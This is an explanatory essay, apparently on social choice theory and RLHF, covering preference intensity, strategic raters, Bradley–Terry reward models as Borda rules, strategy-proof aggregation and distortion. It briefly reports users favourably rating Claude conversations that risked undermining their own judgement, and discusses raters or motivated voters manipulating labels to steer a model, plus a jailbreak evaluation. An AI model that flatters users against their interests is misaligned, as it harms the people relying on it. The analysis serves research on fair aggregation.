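The rule also fails the stricter standard that telling the truth be each member's best choice whatever the others report, which no anonymous cardinal rule can meet. It works only because members have to guess what the others will report. A distant member who opposed the plan and knew that both neighbours had reported 10 would write −100 and block it.

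### The price of one person, one vote

Many organisations already weight votes by stakes. Azrieli's examples include shareholders, whose votes usually count in proportion to their shares. Where one person, one vote is the norm, he measures the share of expected welfare lost by using the best rule based on vote counts instead of the best weighted rule.

Suppose all members have the same probability of being in favour and each has as much at stake on one side as on the other. The welfare lost by using simple majority instead of a weighted rule then rises or stays the same when stakes shift from members who care less to members who care more. Welfare under simple majority depends only on the total stakes, while a weighted rule can produce more welfare when stakes are concentrated. The loss is largest when members are as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, since the two rules usually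 agree when the vote is lopsided. If some members are more likely to be in favour than others, greater inequality in stakes can also reduce the loss.

The worst case is a group in which only one member cares. In a group of five, that member gets their way 11/16 of the time under simple majority, as Rae calculated, and always under the weighted rule. If winning is worth 1 to the member and losing 0, simple majority loses 5/16, or 31%, of the weighted rule's welfare, and this loss approaches 50% as the group grows. Azrieli's 2015 draft counts losing as −1, which raises the loss to 62.5% for the group of five and the limit to 100%.

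These percentages depend on where we put zero. In the pool example, unanimity loses 47.5% of the achievable welfare if the status quo counts as zero. In Azrieli's draft, rejecting a plan counts as the opposite of adopting it, so avoiding a loss of 100 is worth as much as gaining 100. On that scale, the best rule yields 100 and unanimity yields 95.25, so unanimity loses only 4.75%. Azrieli and colleagues are measuring gains over the status quo when they find that intensity can almost double welfare. The members would mostly notice that unanimity rejects half of the good plans, and that those plans are worth far less than the disasters it prevents.

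### Three or more options

With two options, everyone who prefers the same one does best by making the same report, however strong their preference. With three, people with the same ranking can disagree about which trade-offs to accept, and their choices then reveal intensity. In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) study two people choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian to English and English to Chinese, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each has a utility of 1 for their favourite, 0 for their least favourite and t for the English compromise, where t is between 0 and 1 and known only to that person. The compromise gives the highest total welfare if the two values of t add up to more than 1.

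Suppose we ask each person whether they would rather have English food for certain or toss a coin between Italian and Chinese. The toss is worth 1/2 to each of them, so a truthful person chooses English when t, their value for English food, is above 1/2. They go to the English restaurant if both choose it and toss the coin otherwise. Neither can gain by lying, whatever the other answers. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, expected welfare is 1.125. Always choosing the same restaurant or always tossing the coin yields 1, and someone who knew both values of t could achieve 1.167. So with two people and no payments, one question about intensity achieves three quarters of the possible gain. Raters who only say which of two responses is better never choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

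Börgers and Postl prove that no incentive-compatible rule can secure all of the gain when t can take any value between 0 and 1. But they calculate the loss under the best rules and call it "surprisingly small". Under such a rule, a person gets a higher chance of the compromise by giving up some chance of their favourite instead of paying money.

*Ordinal versus cardinal voting rules* (Kim, 2017) extends the point to larger groups. When there are at least three options and none has an advantage beforehand, some incentive-compatible cardinal rule achieves higher welfare than every ordinal rule. The proof in a 2013 draft of the same title assumes at least five voters whose values come from the same distribution, a case in which intensity is useless with two options. The draft also works through an example with two voters and three options. The best ordinal rule gives each voter's favourite 1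 point, the middle option 1/2 and the last option 0, for a welfare of 1.583. Under Kim's rule, voters also report whether the middle option is worth more or less than about 0.71 to them. The middle option gets 0.85 points if it is worth more and 0.35 if it is worth less, which raises welfare to 1.625. Kim chose the cut-off so that a voter exactly at it is indifferent between the two answers. The improvement is under 3%, much smaller than in the pool example.

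In both of these models, everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, so everyone has equal stakes. Intensity helps there because people value the middle option differently, whereas in the pool example it helps because some people care more than others about the whole decision.

Rules like these have to react abruptly to small changes in what people report. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) considers rules under which a small change in someone's stated utilities, with the same ranking, can only slightly change each option's chances. The same standard applies everywhere, even when all the utilities are tiny. Suppose one person values three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Dividing all of a person's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change which gambles that person prefers, and the paper shows that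 a truthful rule of this kind must treat the original and divided reports alike. But after division by a large enough number, the two people's reports are almost identical, so the rule must treat both people alike too, and only the ranking can matter. If truthful reporting only has to be best on average, the result applies to each voter's average chances rather than to every outcome.

This result doesn't apply to the restaurant question or Kim's cut-off, because in both a tiny change in t can switch the answer. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) calls the smoothness condition strong, and the voting problem doesn't require it. The condition is still appealing in practice, because people who rate their preferences numerically are rarely sure of the second digit.

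## What changes when raters do not try to steer the result

The result that intensity does not affect a two-person vote depends on the assumption that voters misreport whenever it benefits them. If raters report how they feel, the sign lemma does not apply. A developer can then add up the ratings, which can produce higher welfare than every anonymous ordinal rule, even with only two raters who draw their values from the same distribution.

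### Two honest raters

In an example we made up, two raters compare responses A and B. For each rater, the value of A minus the value of B is −10, −1, 1 or 10, with equal probability and independently of the other rater. The table compares adding up the true values with requiring unanimity.

| Values | Probability | Change in welfare from serving A | Adding up | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1/16 | 20 | A | A |
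| 10 and 1 | 1/8 | 11 | A | A |
| 1 and 1 | 1/16 | 2 | A | A |
| 10 and −1 | 1/8 | 9 | A | B |
| 10 and −10, or 1 and −1 | 1/4 | 0 | tie | B |
| 1 and −10 | 1/8 | −9 | B | B |
| Both negative | 1/4 | below 0 | B | B |

If B's welfare is set to zero, adding up honest ratings yields an expected welfare of 3.875. The unanimity rule, which serves A only if both raters prefer it, yields 2.75. The other qualified majority rule, which serves A if either rater prefers it, also yields 2.75, because when the raters disagree it gains 9 as often as it loses 9. Counting preferences therefore loses 1.125, or 29% of the welfare that honest ratings achieve.

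With three such raters, ties are impossible and the loss falls to 15%. As the group grows, the loss approaches 23%. This limit is one minus the ratio of the average intensity (5.5) to the square root of the average squared intensity (7.1). If everyone cared equally, that ratio would be 1 and counting pairwise labels would lose no welfare.

Now suppose that the raters want to win and the scale stops at 10. A rater can exaggerate by writing 10 or −10 every time. If a coin toss settles ties, the raters can expect these utilities:

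| | Rater 2 is honest | Rater 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 is honest** | 1.94 each | 1.25 for rater 1, 2.06 for rater 2 |
| **Rater 1 exaggerates** | 2.06 for rater 1, 1.25 for rater 2 | 1.375 each |

Exaggerating benefits each rater whatever the other does, so both will exaggerate. Their total is then 2.75, and both are worse off than if they had both been honest. When everyone gives the most extreme rating for their preferred option, the rating scale is equivalent to a vote, so here it does no worse than pairwise labels. A mixture of honest and strategic raters can do more harm. Suppose two raters honestly report +1 and a third, whose true value is −1, reports −10. B wins, although most raters prefer A and all three care equally.

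### Who has a reason to steer a model

Paid raters seldom have a stake in the model they help to train, but they do have a reason to satisfy whoever hired them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements. This screening gives raters little reason to push their own views, but it also changes what the labels measure. A rater with a peanut allergy who wants to keep the job will try to guess which recipe the researchers would prefer. Adding up such ratings would not measure the raters' welfare, even if they did the work honestly.

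Payment can also reward honesty directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. These schemes base a person's pay on how their answers compare with other people's. But someone who cares more about the model than about the money may still prefer to misreport.

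People who press feedback buttons in a product may use the next version themselves, which gives them a stake in the result. But each has little influence, and most probably press the button without thinking about training. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on annotators' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. For unvetted users, it proposes using differences in quality between models to filter and weight comparisons. This should catch careless users, but it may miss careful ones who want to steer the result.

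*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to give favourable thumbs ratings to conversations with Claude even when those conversations risked undermining their own judgement. The users rated honestly, but their ratings captured how they felt at the time, which may differ from what was good for them.

Voters on public leaderboards may want a particular developer to win, and the simulations in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) indicate that motivated voters could shift the rankings. Citizens whom a developer asks how a model should behave are probably most like the voters in the theorem. The developer invites them because the outcome affects them, and they often know that others disagree.

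There is little direct evidence that raters misreport to steer a language model. Most of the research proves that misreporting could benefit raters or simulates its effects. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their labels, but few annotators are likely to know that. So for ordinary paid labelling, it seems more accurate to assume that raters answer honestly. That assumption would be risky for a public exercise in which organised groups take part.

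### What protection against manipulation costs

Raters can exaggerate with pairwise labels, though less than with ratings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies raters who choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A rater who slightly prefers A might pick it 60% of the time. Picking it every time pulls the model further towards A, and the paper proves that such a rater always gains by acting as if their preferences were stronger.

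If raters always pick the answer they prefer, they cannot exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently. Under the paper's assumptions, standard RLHF is then strategy-proof, meaning that each rater does best by labeling honestly, whatever the others do. This result applies only to a model that answers in proportion to the fitted probabilities, such as one that gives answer A two thirds of the time after a two-to-one split in its favor. It does not cover a policy that training has pushed to odds of 1,024 to 1, as in the noodle example.

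Methods that estimate each rater's reward and maximise the total are also open to manipulation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with recipes. One rater cares only about speed and another only about health. Recipe A scores 1/2 on both, while B scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on health. With honest labels, A totals 1 and B totals 3/4, so A wins. If the first rater labels as though health counted against a recipe, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The first rater gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate nearly all the achievable welfare by faking a strong view on a feature that nobody cares about.

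Complete protection is expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof method for k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, so with five raters the guarantee is at most a fifth. They use a classic result about voting over three or more options, by which a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person may disagree with everybody else, and those two options may be nearly worthless to everyone. (With only two options to begin with, majority voting is strategy-proof.)

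To do better, they assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently. Their method fits separate weights to each rater's labels and then takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it scores each policy using the medians least favourable to that policy among those consistent with the labels. Using medians limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, changing the 9 to 900 leaves the median at 2. A rater's potential gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as each rater labels more pairs.

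But taking the median also discards sincere intensity. In the noodle example, the three values are +1, +1 and −5, so the median is +1 and the allergic rater gets the peanut sauce. The method's welfare guarantee depends on the median approaching the average as more raters join, which can happen when strong views are equally common on both sides. If a third of raters have the allergy, the median stays at +1 and the average at −1 no matter how many raters join.

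The method also needs many labels from each person. Its error bound includes the term k·√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater. With four times as many raters, each would have to label sixteen times as many pairs to keep this term constant. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, the average person rated only about 20 to 30 pairs.

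A median can fail for another reason when a question has a right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) constructs a case in which one worker is always right and the median worker is always far off. A platform that uses the median would repeat the same error indefinitely, although it could avoid error entirely by following the best worker.

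Wojtowicz and colleagues examine a simpler strategy-proof rule, random dictatorship. For each query, it draws a rater at random and gives the answer that rater prefers. A rater's report matters only if they are drawn, so they have no reason to lie. The developer can replace the lottery with a single model that varies its answers, which can give everyone the same expected utility or come arbitrarily close. In our two-rater example, random dictatorship yields 2.75, the same as voting. In the noodle example, it serves the peanut sauce two thirds of the time, which lowers welfare by 2 on average, compared with 3 under majority rule.

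Random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a few people have a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak one in the opposite direction. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. They inferred how strongly each person felt by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's choices. The fit measures how consistently people chose, so it could easily miss someone with an unusual amount at stake.

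With more than two options, ratings can improve on rankings even if the rule must be strategy-proof, but not by much. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) compares such rules with range voting, in which everyone scores each option from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. The paper scales each voter's utilities so that their favourite option is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. With three options and many voters, the best guarantee of any strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings lies between 61.6% and 64.1% of the maximum welfare. A strategy-proof rule that uses one random voter's scores can guarantee more than 66%, and no strategy-proof rule can guarantee 94%. With two options, the same scaling gives everyone equal stakes, so majority voting is optimal and the 29% loss in our example cannot occur.

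Much of the welfare loss comes from requiring a strategy-proof rule, one under which no rater can gain by lying. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare a method achieves. They prove that distortion under strategy-proof rules grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options, even if the rule uses everyone's utilities. If a small gain from lying is acceptable, a rule can bring distortion close to 1. Raters who care little about the outcome may not bother to lie for a small gain.

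### Deciding many questions together

A rater making a single decision can claim to care strongly without giving anything up. If there are several decisions, a developer can require raters who make a strong claim on one to give up a strong claim on another.

Suppose there are two comparisons like the one in our two-rater example, and each rater must mark exactly one of them as important. The developer counts a marked preference as 10 and an unmarked one as 1, adds up the values for each option, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. Marking a comparison raises the rater's chance of winning it but gives up the same advantage on the other, so a rater who cares more about one will mark that one. A rater who cares equally about both has to pick at random. Jackson and Sonnenschein analyse the same scheme for values of 1 and 2 in an extended draft (2004) of their work on linked decisions. They find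 that it halves the number of wrong decisions compared with separate votes, as it does here.

The published version, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, generalises this to any number of decisions. Each person gets a budget of reports that matches how often they should hold each value. In our example, raters hold strong preferences half the time, so they must mark exactly half of their comparisons. We calculated the resulting welfare for raters who are as truthful as the budget allows:

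| Comparisons decided together | Expected welfare per comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.750 |
| 2 | 3.313 |
| 100 | 3.785 |
| 10,000 | 3.866 |
| Honest ratings without a budget | 3.875 |

Some loss remains because few raters hold strong preferences on exactly half of their comparisons, so the budget forces some false reports. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K for K decisions. Someone who is as truthful as possible is guaranteed nearly the intended utility whatever the others do. With three or more people, the scheme also checks for groups whose reports are suspiciously correlated and replaces those reports with random ones. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one bound in the original paper's definition of approximately truthful reporting, and the theorem holds with that correction.

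The boundary between two and three voters therefore applies only to single decisions. When the same two raters judge many comparisons, a developer can use intensity even if the raters are strategic and their values come from the same distribution.

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes a version that is easier to explain. Committee members receive one vote per meeting and may save it for later. In the simplest case, two members meet twice, and each uses the first vote only if they care more than average about the first decision. If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Casella's formulas imply that welfare is 12.5% higher than under ordinary voting, which closes three eighths of the gap to a decision-maker who knows every value. Casella proves that storable votes always help two voters. With more voters they sometimes don't, though she expects gains if the group is large enough,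 the horizon is long enough or preferences are not too polarised.

People seem able to use storable votes without working out the best strategy. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that participants cast more votes when they cared more. They did not follow the theoretical strategy exactly, but welfare came very close to the prediction. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) ran experiments with a permanent minority in *Minorities and Storable Votes*. The minority occasionally won when it cared a lot and the majority cared little, and total welfare rose or fell slightly. Casella and Gelman (2008) extended the proposal from committees to referenda.

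A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so a developer could give each rater a limited number of strong marks. But under the budget in our example, a person who rates only about 25 pairs would have to misreport around 8% of them. If paid raters would be honest anyway, those errors would bring no benefit, except perhaps by correcting for people who use a rating scale differently. The theory also assumes that each report affects only its own decision. In a reward model, a label on one peanut recipe shifts the scores of many others, so a strategic rater would save strong marks for the pairs that most affect other scores.

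If everyone has the same budget, a strong mark also shows only that a rater cares more about that comparison than about their others. This could help the allergic rater, who could use a strong mark on the peanut sauce while the other two saved theirs for something they cared about more. But a rater for whom nearly every comparison matters would get no more strong marks than one who hardly cares about any. Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem allows a different budget for each person, which could correct this, but the developer would have to know who has high stakes and track who sent which report.

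## What a Bradley–Terry reward model keeps of intensity

Giving raters a limited number of marks for strong preferences would deliberately record intensity. A standard reward model is trained only on raters' choices, but these can still carry some information about intensity because people tend to choose more consistently when they care more. How much of this information the model keeps depends on how the training loss combines conflicting labels.

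### The voting rule inside the loss

Take a single prompt, an unlimited supply of labels and a reward model that can give each response any score. Developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from the same pool. Let P(y beats z) be the share of labels that favour y over z, and let r(y) be the score of y. If training raises r(y) slightly, the loss changes in proportion to

average over z of [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y beats z) ]

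where z is a random response from the pool. This is the gap between the win rate that the scores predict for y and its actual win rate. At the lowest possible loss the gap is zero for every response, so

average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and this function is the same for every response because all responses are compared with the same pool. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

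Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley, Terry and others later rediscovered the equation. These early papers assumed that the win rates came from one Bradley–Terry model, which rules out most mixtures of people with different tastes. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for human feedback, where the labels come from people who disagree.

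Their paper also contains an example in which the Borda ranking goes wrong even though every majority is right. The raters always pick the response with the higher utility:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
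| Fitted reward (C set to 0) | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A has more than twice the average utility of B, and 60% of raters prefer A to B. But the fitted model gives B the highest reward, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. The fitted rewards imply that A beats B in 46% of comparisons, when the true figure is 60%.

In the last row, developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Each comparison then counts as a complete win or loss, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats. This is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. Here it picks A. (The best-fitting scores would now be infinitely far apart, so training needs a small penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda result still holds with this penalty.) The Copeland rule still ignores intensity,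 but it does better in this example because the majorities happen to agree with average utility.

With only two responses, both rules reduce to a simple majority of labels. If a share p of the labels favours A, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which changes sign at one half regardless of how much the raters have at stake. A threshold of one half is too low when opponents lose three times what supporters gain, since the best threshold for identical voters is then three quarters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most labels favour responses that omit information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which helps the majority slightly and harms the minority a great deal.

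### What other responses in the pool add

A larger pool lets the reward model reflect how far apart two responses are in a rater's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across raters, meaning the share of the pool it beats in each rater's ranking. If the pool in the noodle example had three more recipes, the two raters who like peanut sauce might rank it first and soy and ginger second, while the allergic rater ranked soy and ginger first and peanut sauce last. Peanut sauce would then beat a random rival 67% of the time, compared with 83% for soy and ginger, so the reward model would correctly score soy and ginger higher.

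It would do the same if the third rater had no allergy and found peanut sauce only slightly worse than the other four. A response's place in a ranking is only a rough guide to its utility, because a response in last place can't be ranked any lower, however bad it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

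Borda scores also tend to reward compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of users. One group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. Medium summaries get the highest Borda score, although their average utility is 1 and long and short summaries each average 1.33.

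The ranking depends on the pool of responses as well as on the raters. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited labels. To see how often this might matter, they estimated the utility of each answer to 1,519 Pew opinion survey questions for groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. These figures are only a rough indication because they inferred the utilities from the groups' answers.

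Developers may also compare some pairs more often than others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the match with Borda scores can then fail. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Arena, for example, shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Scoring all responses with one network can break the match too. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank a response below one that every rater likes less. This happens because misranking that pair lets the model fit other comparisons better. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that taking majorities first does not solve this, because any rule for such rewards that depends only on majority preferences will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference too.

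### How random choice lets intensity in

People don't always pick the response they prefer, especially when they barely prefer it. Suppose each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(rater picks A) = σ( β · (u(A) − u(B)) )

Here u is the rater's utility, and the choice sharpness β measures how reliably the rater picks the response with the higher utility. A rater with a strong preference now produces more consistent labels than one with a weak preference.

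Suppose 60% of raters gain 0.1 from A and 40% lose 0.5. The average difference is 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14, so B is better on average, although most raters prefer A. With unlimited labels, the win rates are:

| β | Supporters who pick A | Opponents who pick B | A's win rate | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 46.6% | B |
| 5 | 62.2% | 92.4% | 40.4% | B |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.3% | 44.1% | B |
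| 16 | 83.2% | over 99.9% | 49.9% | B |
| 20 | 88.1% | over 99.9% | 52.8% | A |
| 50 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 59.6% | A |

At low β, the opponents' greater consistency outweighs their smaller number. By β = 10 they already pick B almost every time, so a higher β mainly makes the supporters more consistent. Once β passes about 16, A wins most comparisons even though it is the wrong response, and as β grows further its win rate approaches 60%, its share of the vote.

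The number 16 depends on the units of utility, since only the product of β and the utility difference affects a choice. In terms of behaviour, the labels favour the wrong response when supporters pick A more than about five times in six, because five sixths of 60% is half of all labels. People with a mild preference could plausibly be that consistent. If raters were strategic and always picked the response they prefer, the win rate would be 60% however strong or weak their preferences were.

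Low β works because the logistic function is almost straight near zero. For small differences,

A's win rate ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) · (average utility difference)

At β = 1 this gives 46.5%, very close to the true value. Gölz and colleagues compare Bradley–Terry with a simpler voting model in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to their utility for it. Vote totals then estimate total utility without bias, so a large enough sample finds the best option. Bradley–Terry choices don't guarantee this because the logistic curve flattens out, so an extra unit of utility changes the choices of someone who feels strongly much less than those of someone nearly indifferent.

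Even a low β therefore doesn't protect raters who have a great deal to lose. Shirali and colleagues consider two responses with β = 1. For 90% of raters the second response is better by 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive and lose 10.5. On average the second response is worse by 0.6, but it wins 56% of comparisons. The offended raters reject it almost every time, and would do so whether they lost 5 or 50.

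Random choice also makes the signal harder to detect. In the 60–40 example, a developer would need about 865 labels for A's win rate to be two standard errors below one half at β = 1, and about 82,000 at β = 0.1. About 110 would be enough at β = 5, where the labels favour B most clearly. HelpSteer3-Preference has only three to five labels per pair, so a reward model could detect such a difference only by combining many similar comparisons.

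The example also gives every rater the same β. If β varies, a careful rater with a difference of 0.1 and β = 50 has the same label probabilities as a careless rater with a difference of 0.5 and β = 10. The reward model would then give extra weight to careful raters, whether or not they have more at stake.

### Equal win rates can hide different welfare

Could a better method recover average utility from the same labels? Consider two populations of Bradley–Terry raters with β = 1:

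| | 20% of raters | 80% of raters | A's win rate | Average gain from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | Gain 2.197 and pick A 90% of the time | Lose 0.405 and pick A 40% of the time | 0.18 + 0.32 = 50% | +0.115 |
| **Population 2** | Lose 2.197 and pick A 10% of the time | Gain 0.405 and pick A 60% of the time | 0.02 + 0.48 = 50% | −0.115 |

Serving A raises welfare in population 1 and lowers it in population 2. If each label comes from a different anonymous rater, the labels from either population are distributed like fair coin tosses. No method can distinguish the populations from these labels, however many there are, so whichever response it chooses will be wrong for one population.

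The same construction works for almost any way of choosing. Let F be the link function, which turns a utility difference t into the probability of picking A, with F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Define g(t) = F(t) − 1/2, and assume that g(t) is positive whenever t is. Let a share q of raters gain s from A while the rest lose t. A's win rate is exactly one half if

q · g(s) = (1 − q) · g(t)

For any positive s and t, some share q satisfies this. The average gain from A is then q·s − (1 − q)·t, which is zero only if g(s)/s = g(t)/t. If that held for every s and t, g would be proportional to its input and F would be a straight line. So if F is not linear, some s and t give a win rate of one half and a nonzero average gain. Reversing everyone's preferences leaves the win rate at one half and flips the sign of the average gain.

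If F is linear, say F(t) = 1/2 + c·t, the win rate is 1/2 plus c times the average utility difference, so labels identify the response with the higher average utility. But F(t) is a probability and must stay between 0 and 1, so a linear F can describe choices only if utility differences have an upper limit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the case where raters always pick what they prefer. In one of their populations, half the raters gain 3 and half lose 1; in the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The labels split evenly in both, although the first population gains on average and the second loses. Gölz and colleagues extend the idea to many responses. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response, and everyone else gets a little from each of the others. With the right group sizes, every response beats every other exactly half the time. The special response has the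 highest average utility, but with one label per rater, no method can identify it better than chance.

Labels can still rank responses correctly if people disagree about all of them in the same way. Suppose each rater's utility for a response is the response's average utility plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent draws from one distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on that distribution, the reward model then ranks responses by average utility, even if raters never choose at random. Ordinary differences in taste over two similar recipes might roughly fit this assumption. Peanut allergies don't, because they give a few raters very low utility for peanut sauce but not for soy and ginger.

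### Learning average utility without knowing the raters

Shirali and colleagues explain why average utility is the natural target. Adding a constant to all of one rater's utilities changes none of that rater's choices, so we can't infer the constant from labels. Maximising the utility of the worst-off rater, or the product of everyone's utilities, can give different answers depending on these constants. They prove that, under weak conditions, only maximising a weighted sum of utilities gives an answer that doesn't depend on them, and with equal weights this is the same as maximising the average.

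They then prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels, for any continuous link function. In one proof, they multiply everyone's utilities by 1,000 and add enough indifferent raters that the original group makes up only 0.1% of the total. The averages stay the same, but every win rate is within 0.05 percentage points of one half. With a larger multiplier and proportionally more indifferent raters, the labels get arbitrarily close to coin tosses, so no fixed number of labels is enough to do better than chance for every such population. The argument relies on utilities that can grow without limit. When utilities have a fixed range, labels can still point to the wrong response, but the loss in average utility is bounded for a given β.

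Anonymous labels also don't show how much raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove this for methods that, like the Bradley–Terry loss, minimise a sum with one term per label. With enough data, such a sum depends on the raters only through the win rates, and a population of indifferent raters can have the same win rates as one divided between strong, opposing preferences.

Suppose instead that the developer can identify a few types of rater and gets a label from each type on every pair. If the choices are independent and β = 1, the odds that all types pick A rather than all picking B are the product of their individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of their utility differences. The developer can therefore estimate the difference in total utility from the unanimous labels. In the noodle example, where the differences are +1, +1 and −5, A gets 49% of all labels but wins only about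 5% of the cases where all three types agree, because the odds are e^(−3), or about 1 to 20.

Only 7.5% of the comparisons end in agreement, so most of the data goes unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods, which train the policy on labels without a separate reward model, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of rater, any direct method guaranteed to find the best policy given enough data must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results would use all the data, but training would take more compute. HelpSteer3-Preference's filter for disagreement does not provide the same guarantee, because it does not ensure that every type of rater judges every pair.

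In a test with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average utility in 89.6% of test cases, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. The standard method's high score suggests that labels are often enough to identify the better response even when raters disagree. But preferences about length are a mild test, since none of the simulated users had as much at stake as someone with an allergy.

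To get more information from anonymous labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. The training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels without indicating which was which. They then scored each response by the low end of its range, so that a response that did badly on either standard would get a low score. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the unsafe response 25.1% of the time. The best of the new models did so 13.4% of the time, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%).

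When labels are anonymous, the width of the predicted range has to depend on assumptions about its shape. A model that predicts such a range may show that people disagree about the peanut sauce, and a cautious developer could then avoid it, but the developer still wouldn't know how much anyone stood to lose.

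## How much welfare pairwise labels can lose

Even if labels lead a developer to the wrong response, the mistake may cost very little. Distortion measures how much welfare a method can lose in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues adapted this measure from voting theory to language models. In their model, every rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response to a prompt. Let W be the average utility of a response or policy. For a given population of raters and unlimited labels, the ratio is

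W(best policy) / W(policy the method learns)

A method's distortion is the highest ratio, in any population, of the best policy's average utility to the average utility of the policy the method picks. The best policy is the single policy someone would choose for everybody if they knew every rater's utilities. Perfect ratings could not lead to a better one, so distortion limits how much ratings could add. If a method's distortion is 2, perfect ratings could at most double average utility.

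As in the pool example, the ratio depends on where zero lies. If we rescale the noodle example so that the allergic rater values the peanut sauce at 0 and soy and ginger at 1, the other two raters value the peanut sauce 0.2 more than soy and ginger. If soy and ginger is worth 0 to them, serving the peanut sauce lowers average utility from 0.33 to 0.13, a ratio of 2.5. If they would enjoy either dish and value soy and ginger at 0.8, the labels and utility differences stay the same, but average utility falls from 0.87 to 0.67, a ratio of only 1.3.

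### Why random choice limits the loss

Voting theorists first studied distortion for voters who always rank options by utility. With such voters, the loss grows with the number of options. Suppose there are ten responses, each the favourite of a tenth of the raters. One group values its favourite at 1, and the other nine groups barely care which response is chosen. The rankings don't show which group cares, so no method can reliably pick that group's favourite more than one time in ten, and the distortion is about ten. With 100 responses, it would be about 100.

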